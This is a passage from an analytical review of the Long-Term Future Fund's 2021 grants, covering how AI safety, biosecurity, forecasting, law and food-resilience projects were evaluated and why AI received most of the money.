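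Sempere was slightly disappointed by the result but thought it might mean that the managers had taken about the right amount of risk. The table can't show whether they had, because one enormous success could be worth more than all the failures cost. He also judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable, not by how much good it did. One grant he rated a success gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

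Sempere's most useful finding for the 2021 grants is that people who had already done similar work did significantly better. This supports Hubinger's willingness to fund people with a good record, but Sempere relied on quick searches, which would also favour people who publish a lot. His review provides almost no evidence about students, because only one of the grants he covered was for upskilling.

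Wentworth has regularly published accounts of his later work. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) describes his plan to simulate physical systems and check whether a short summary of one part captured everything relevant to distant parts. The calculations were far too large to do directly. He had a method for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and hoped to treat more complicated systems as many small linear pieces. This failed because chaos depends on a system's behavior over a wide range of states, which can't be determined from any small piece.

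Wentworth turned to theory and proved what he called the Telephone Theorem. When information passes through a long series of layers, each layer can lose some of it but cannot add any, so the amount left must eventually level off. The remaining information must be carried by quantities that stay exactly the same from one layer to the next. In a box of gas, for instance, collisions soon wipe out everything useful for prediction except the energy, the volume and the number of particles, so a superintelligent machine would have to rely on the same three numbers as a human. After six months, Wentworth had this theorem and some related mathematics but had not yet run the experiments.

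Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) examined the work in detail in *Natural Abstractions*. They wrote out formal proofs of several results, including the Telephone Theorem, and criticised the programme's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more general result. It covers two agents that make the same predictions using different internal concepts, and shows when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into the other's. Roughly, it must be possible to work out the concept from many separate parts of the system, and once the concept is known, those parts must reveal nothing more about each other. The temperature of a gas is an example, since a thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the box. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions do, which matters because real systems rarely meet them exactly.

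In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth called this a major foothold but wrote that he did not yet know what the next one would look like. One commenter doubted that it was much progress and thought he was generalising from too few examples. The research area remains small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety work, estimates that it has between one and ten full-time researchers, although others study related questions.

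The managers were right that Wentworth would keep producing original work, and $35,000 was a modest price for the start of it. They did not get the test he had proposed, and researchers still disagree about whether the theory will help align an AI system. His grant is also a poor guide to how the average grantee did, because it is a single case and the managers had picked it out as a highlight of the spring round.

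The evidence on the places to train is mainly Bergal's own opinion. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she named Krueger among a handful of grantees that stood out as great. She did not give reasons, and she was reviewing a fund that she chaired.

### Who the managers could see

Rebecca Kagan, the former manager who called the fund insular, wrote in a reply to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the managers found it easy to fund effective altruists and members of the LessWrong community, but were much less likely to find promising people outside those circles. Kagan had left because of other duties after FTX collapsed. She decided not to return because she had become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles, with little supervision. She thought the fund should hire managers with more time and less expertise.

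The reasoning behind the 2021 grants fits this description. References from MIRI helped Wentworth, a manager was mentoring Shimi, and Turner's first grant had depended on the opinions of researchers Habryka trusted. There were exceptions, such as the $2,491 Hubinger recommended for a newcomer whom almost none of the managers had heard of. He liked the idea of studying how altruism evolved, and the small sum made the decision easier.

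In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) summarised Habryka's view of how people usually got a grant for alignment research. They wrote an application that showed a real understanding of the problem, which was rare, had a reference from someone the managers trusted, or had published writing online that showed the same understanding. Wentworth advised newcomers to start by writing, a route open to strangers if they could afford to work unpaid first. He expected to earn about $90,000 that year and spent only a day on each application, but he had left his job in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later.

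Kagan added that new organisations with large budgets took especially long to assess, which pushed the managers towards funding individuals and relying on Open Philanthropy's opinion. In 2021, Gooen had estimated that a typical $20,000 project took about 10 hours to evaluate, while a $4 million project could easily take more than 60, even if it asked the fund for only $20,000. The managers would then be granting $333 per hour of work instead of $2,000. A small grant would also give them little influence over what a large organisation did. A manager working three to ten hours a week would need 6 to 20 weeks for a 60-hour evaluation, and the fund was aiming to answer everyone within six weeks.

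## The balance between AI safety and other fields

The three 2021 payout reports describe 75 grants that the fund itself paid for, and about two-thirds of this money went to AI. The table sorts each grant by its main subject. The AI group includes technical safety research, governance, economics and forecasts about AI, and training for any of these. Programmes that dealt with several risks are in the last group, even if many of their participants were likely to end up working on AI.

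| Field | Grants | May report | July report | December report | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 | $1,025,814 | $713,445 | $1,159,075 | $2,898,334 | 67% |
| Pandemics and biosecurity | 9 | $155,500 | $0 | $352,010 | $507,510 | 12% |
| Forecasting | 4 | $42,000 | $200,000 | $14,900 | $256,900 | 6% |
| Law and institutions | 4 | $135,000 | $13,011 | $50,000 | $198,011 | 5% |
| Food after a catastrophe | 2 | $0 | $3,600 | $27,000 | $30,600 | 1% |
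| General and other | 16 | $292,481 | $52,413 | $62,117 | $407,011 | 9% |
| All | 75 | $1,650,795 | $982,469 | $1,665,102 | $4,298,366 | 100% |

AI received 62% of the grant money in the May report, 73% in July and 70% in December. AI grants averaged about $72,000, against $40,000 for the rest, so AI made up only a little over half of the grants.

The hardest grant to classify was $80,000 for Logan Strohl to develop a method for making progress on questions that nobody yet knows how to approach. Habryka hoped the method would help AI alignment researchers, among others. Counting the grant as AI would raise AI's share to 67% in the May report and 69% for the year. Four of the AI grants, together worth $406,223, were for governance and policy. Counting those as policy instead would lower AI's share for the year to 58%.

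The December figures leave out two grants that the managers passed to private funders and two that the recipients kept out of the report. The itemised grants fall $416,475 short of the total in the text of the December report. AI's share for the year was between about 61%, if none of that difference went to AI, and about 70%, if all of it did.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, a participant found that the fund had given 19 times as much money to AI as to pandemics. The participant had counted only five pandemic grants, worth $114,000 in total, in the fund's whole history. In 2021 the fund gave more than four times that amount to pandemics and biosecurity, and the ratio fell to about 6 to 1. But two grants, for a contact-tracing app and a biology degree, made up 69% of the 2021 pandemic and biosecurity money. Without them the ratio would have been 18 to 1.

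### Pandemics

The fund gave $100,000 to NOVID, a contact-tracing app founded by Po-Shen Loh. Ordinary contact-tracing apps tell people after they have met someone infected, but NOVID warned them while an infection was still several steps away in their network of contacts, so that they could take precautions.

Ozzie Gooen, who evaluated the application, was very sceptical at first because most COVID projects seemed to have little to do with the long-term future. He changed his mind after several researchers the managers trusted, some of them in biosecurity, gave mildly or highly positive opinions. He also used the app for about three weeks and saw no cases, which he attributed to staying at home a lot and the app having few users nearby.

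Gooen thought that using NOVID during COVID could show whether the method would help in later pandemics, and that the team's experience would be useful then. But he was not sure it would work against a pandemic severe enough to threaten extinction. The app also needed many users in the same area to be useful, and a small, young team might struggle to win governments' trust. He judged it as he would a technology start-up, with a small chance of a large success.

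He also thought that NOVID suited other funders better, but they would have taken a few more months to decide. The managers therefore made the grant as an advance on money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund might award later. The Long-Term Future Fund would get back any part of that award above $100,000, up to the full $100,000 advance. It would lose its money only if the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave little or nothing, which would probably mean that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers thought less of the project.

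BugSeq, an online company that analysed genetic sequences, received $37,500 to hire a bioinformatician. It worked on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can therefore detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Daniel Eth had no background in biosecurity, so he asked a specialist, who thought the technology was generally valuable. Eth saw clear defensive uses for it and no offensive ones. He was especially interested in BugSeq's work on detecting mutations because it might help show that a virus was engineered, and he worried more about engineered pandemics than natural ones. The Canadian government had offered to match the grant. Eth was still unsure how much good the company would do.

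The fund granted $250,000, as much as its largest grant for a PhD, to a student from Belgium who wanted to reduce biological risks. The money covered four years of tuition, housing and meals for a degree at the University of California San Diego. Without the grant, the student would have worked for several years to save the money or taken out a large loan. A biosecurity researcher gave a positive reference, and Bergal spoke with the student and found that they had a reasonable understanding of the subject.

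Bergal argued that a good university helps a person's career and brings them closer to others working on the long-term future. She thought this argument was stronger if the university was better, was near a city where many such people work, or had many students who already think about these questions. In Bergal and colleagues' December report, she cited a website that ranked the university tenth in the world for biological sciences as evidence of its quality, but she gave no evidence on the other two points.

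Bergal raised her worry about feigned interest when she explained this grant. Almost anyone would value a degree, but few people would want a grant to write about biological risks unless they cared about the subject. An undergraduate also has little past work to show. The reference and the conversation were reasonable checks, but they are weak protection for a grant of this size, since the student would not choose a career until years later.

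The fund made a similar bet with a smaller grant of $18,000 to Toby Bonvoisin, for the first seven months of a doctorate at Oxford on how respiratory viruses spread in hospitals. Bergal did not think the topic would do much to prevent a global catastrophe, but she thought that people new to biosecurity should put skills and qualifications ahead of immediate results. A call with Bonvoisin also persuaded her that he was likely to work on long-term risks later.

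### The forecasting tournament

Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock planned a $572,000 tournament on existential risk. The fund paid $200,000 and another donor paid the rest. Tetlock was well known for identifying "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

Under the original plan, a panel of experts would choose 10 long-run questions about existential risk and 20 short-run questions whose answers might serve as early warnings. The experts and two groups of superforecasters would then answer all 30 questions and explain their answers.

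The organisers could score the short-run questions with a standard method such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

Paying forecasters for accuracy does not work for a question about human extinction by 2100, because they can't wait that long to be paid, and if the answer were yes, no one would be alive to receive the money. The organisers planned to use reciprocal scoring, which splits forecasters into two groups and rewards each forecaster for being close to the other group's median answer. If the other group is thinking carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to think carefully too. However, two groups with the same mistaken assumptions will match each other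 and score well.

The experts would then join the superforecasters in two teams and write arguments for the superforecasters' median forecasts. Each team would earn more the further its arguments moved the other team's experts towards those forecasts. Finally, members of the public would make their own forecasts and revise them after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. Half would also see the explanations, so the organisers could measure whether good explanations made people more accurate.

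Bergal wanted estimates of existential risk that outsiders would take more seriously than the best available, which she guessed were those in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The organisers knew a lot about forecasting but less about existential risk, so she asked Max Daniel of the EA Infrastructure Fund to check in with them regularly.

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause, and months of argument hardly brought their estimates closer together. In 2025 the organisers scored the early short-run questions and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the median superforecaster had expected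 in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

So the scoring did not show which group to believe about extinction. But the grant did produce the public estimates Bergal had asked for, from people with a known record, and a test of some of their other forecasts. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she listed the tournament among the fund's great grants.

### Law, voting and food

The Legal Priorities Project received $135,000 to hire two legal researchers and someone to run its operations. The researchers would examine research that could be used for good or harm, and how constitutions might protect future generations. The organisation hoped this academic work would eventually influence policymakers.

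Eth was not completely convinced, because he suspected that principled academic arguments rarely cause a policy, even when politicians cite them to justify one. But he thought the group's research agenda was very good, and that its members' impressive degrees would matter more in law than they usually did. Few people had tried this approach, so even a failure would teach funders something about the area. The grant, one of the fund's largest outside AI, helped to build the organisation, which now works on AI and has renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI.

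The Center for Election Science received $50,000 to campaign for approval voting in American cities. Under this system, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose 40 voters out of 100 support only candidate A, 35 support only B, and 25 prefer C but also approve of B. A wins with 40 votes if everyone has a single vote, but B wins with 60 under approval voting.

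Gleave thought approval voting would favour candidates with broad support and so make politics more stable. The centre had won ballot initiatives in Fargo and St Louis at about $10 per voter, and he was confident that it could win in other cities. However, most local governments matter little to the long-term future, and approval voting makes no real difference to a presidential race between two candidates. He thought the most plausible benefit was that successful examples would persuade new international institutions or other countries to adopt the system. That would require a local campaign to set off a long chain of events, and one of the two early successes has already been reversed. North Dakota banned approval voting in 2025, which ended its use in Fargo.

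Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago in New Zealand, received $27,000 to hire a researcher. They studied which islands could survive a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. They found that some places could probably grow enough food for their people through a nuclear winter. But food alone would not guarantee that a technological society could survive if trade broke down. The project cost less than the fund's average grant outside AI and had a clear result by the time Gleave wrote it up. The fund gave only one other grant on the subject, $3,600 for an undergraduate to study farming after a nuclear war.

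### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The fund gave $177,000 to help set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as an independent charity. The centre had been part of the University of Oxford, but its head, Allan Dafoe, had taken a senior job at the AI company DeepMind and could no longer lead it there. The new organisation asked for $257,000 to cover three months' pay for the person setting it up, the salaries of its first two employees and its legal costs. Another funder covered the other $80,000.

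The centre studied how governments, companies and international bodies should deal with AI systems, rather than technical ways to make them safe. Bergal had learned from its reports on China's AI strategy and on the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. But she guessed that the centre had done the most good by training people who went on to work in the field. In her July report with colleagues, she said her main concern was that it would attract fewer talented people without Oxford's name.

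If this grant counted as policy instead of AI, AI's share in the July report would be 55% rather than 73%. Later in the year, the fund also gave Noemi Dreksler $99,551 to run surveys for the centre, including one of economists' views on AI. Bergal hoped a specialist could run surveys cheaply enough for other researchers to order them when they had a decision to make. The two grants brought the fund's support for the centre's work to about $277,000, more than it gave to all the projects on law and other institutions combined.

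### Why AI received most of the money

The managers attributed the mix of fields mostly to who applied. In the December 2020 session, one of them wrote that the fund's grants depended heavily on its applications and were not an ideal division of money between fields. Scores varied more within fields than between them, so the managers rarely had to decide which field mattered most. The same manager was about equally excited about extra work on AI, biosecurity and general longtermist research.

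The greater number of AI applications was probably the largest cause, but it cannot be the only one. Gleave said the fund had received a reasonable number of biosecurity applications and accepted relatively few of them, though it had received substantially more applications on AI. In 2021 it made more than four times as many AI grants as grants for pandemics and biosecurity. If it was still accepting a smaller share of the biosecurity applications, the ratio of AI to biosecurity applications must have been lower than the ratio of grants. The managers did not publish the figures by field needed to check this.

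Gleave said one reason for the low acceptance rate was that many biosecurity applicants wanted to raise awareness in a general way. He thought such work could easily go wrong unless they knew exactly whom to reach and what those people needed to hear. The managers were also careful with projects that might do serious harm. When several funders can each approve a project alone, the most optimistic one may fund a harmful project that most of the others would refuse. Gleave estimated that this concern affected fewer than 10% of the fund's decisions, but a higher proportion in biosecurity, policy and community building.

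The managers' expertise probably mattered as well. Vollmer said that the fund prioritised AI partly because of its comparative advantage and partly for reasons that others in effective altruism had already given. This fits poorly with the claim that the mix of grants simply followed the applications. Of the 17 grants in the table that Hubinger evaluated, 16 were for AI. In EA Funds' May report, by contrast, Eth and Gooen both relied on outside specialists to judge the pandemic projects. The team probably found it easier to recognise good AI projects, but none of the managers said they had rejected a good biosecurity project for lack of expertise.

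Spending by other funders is a less convincing explanation. It helps to explain why the fund did so little on climate change, which the managers thought already had plenty of money. But Open Philanthropy was funding both AI and biosecurity, with about $1.50 going to AI for every $1 to biosecurity, according to the participant who had counted the fund's grants. Gleave considered biosecurity the more neglected of the two, so a fund that was filling gaps should have favoured it.

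The same participant doubted that the fund would ever find the best biosecurity projects through an open application form. Relatively few effective altruists worked in the field, and large research centres were unlikely to apply to a small fund. The managers did not have time to look for projects themselves.

The mix of grants may also have reinforced itself, because people look at past grants when they decide whether to apply. In 2025, the fund's website still invited applications on pandemics and nuclear conflict. FJehn (2025) wrote that August in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI and biosecurity?* that the fund's recent grants were overwhelmingly for AI, with some for biosecurity and community projects. FJehn and several acquaintances had applied with projects on other catastrophic risks, but FJehn could not find any recent grant for such a project.
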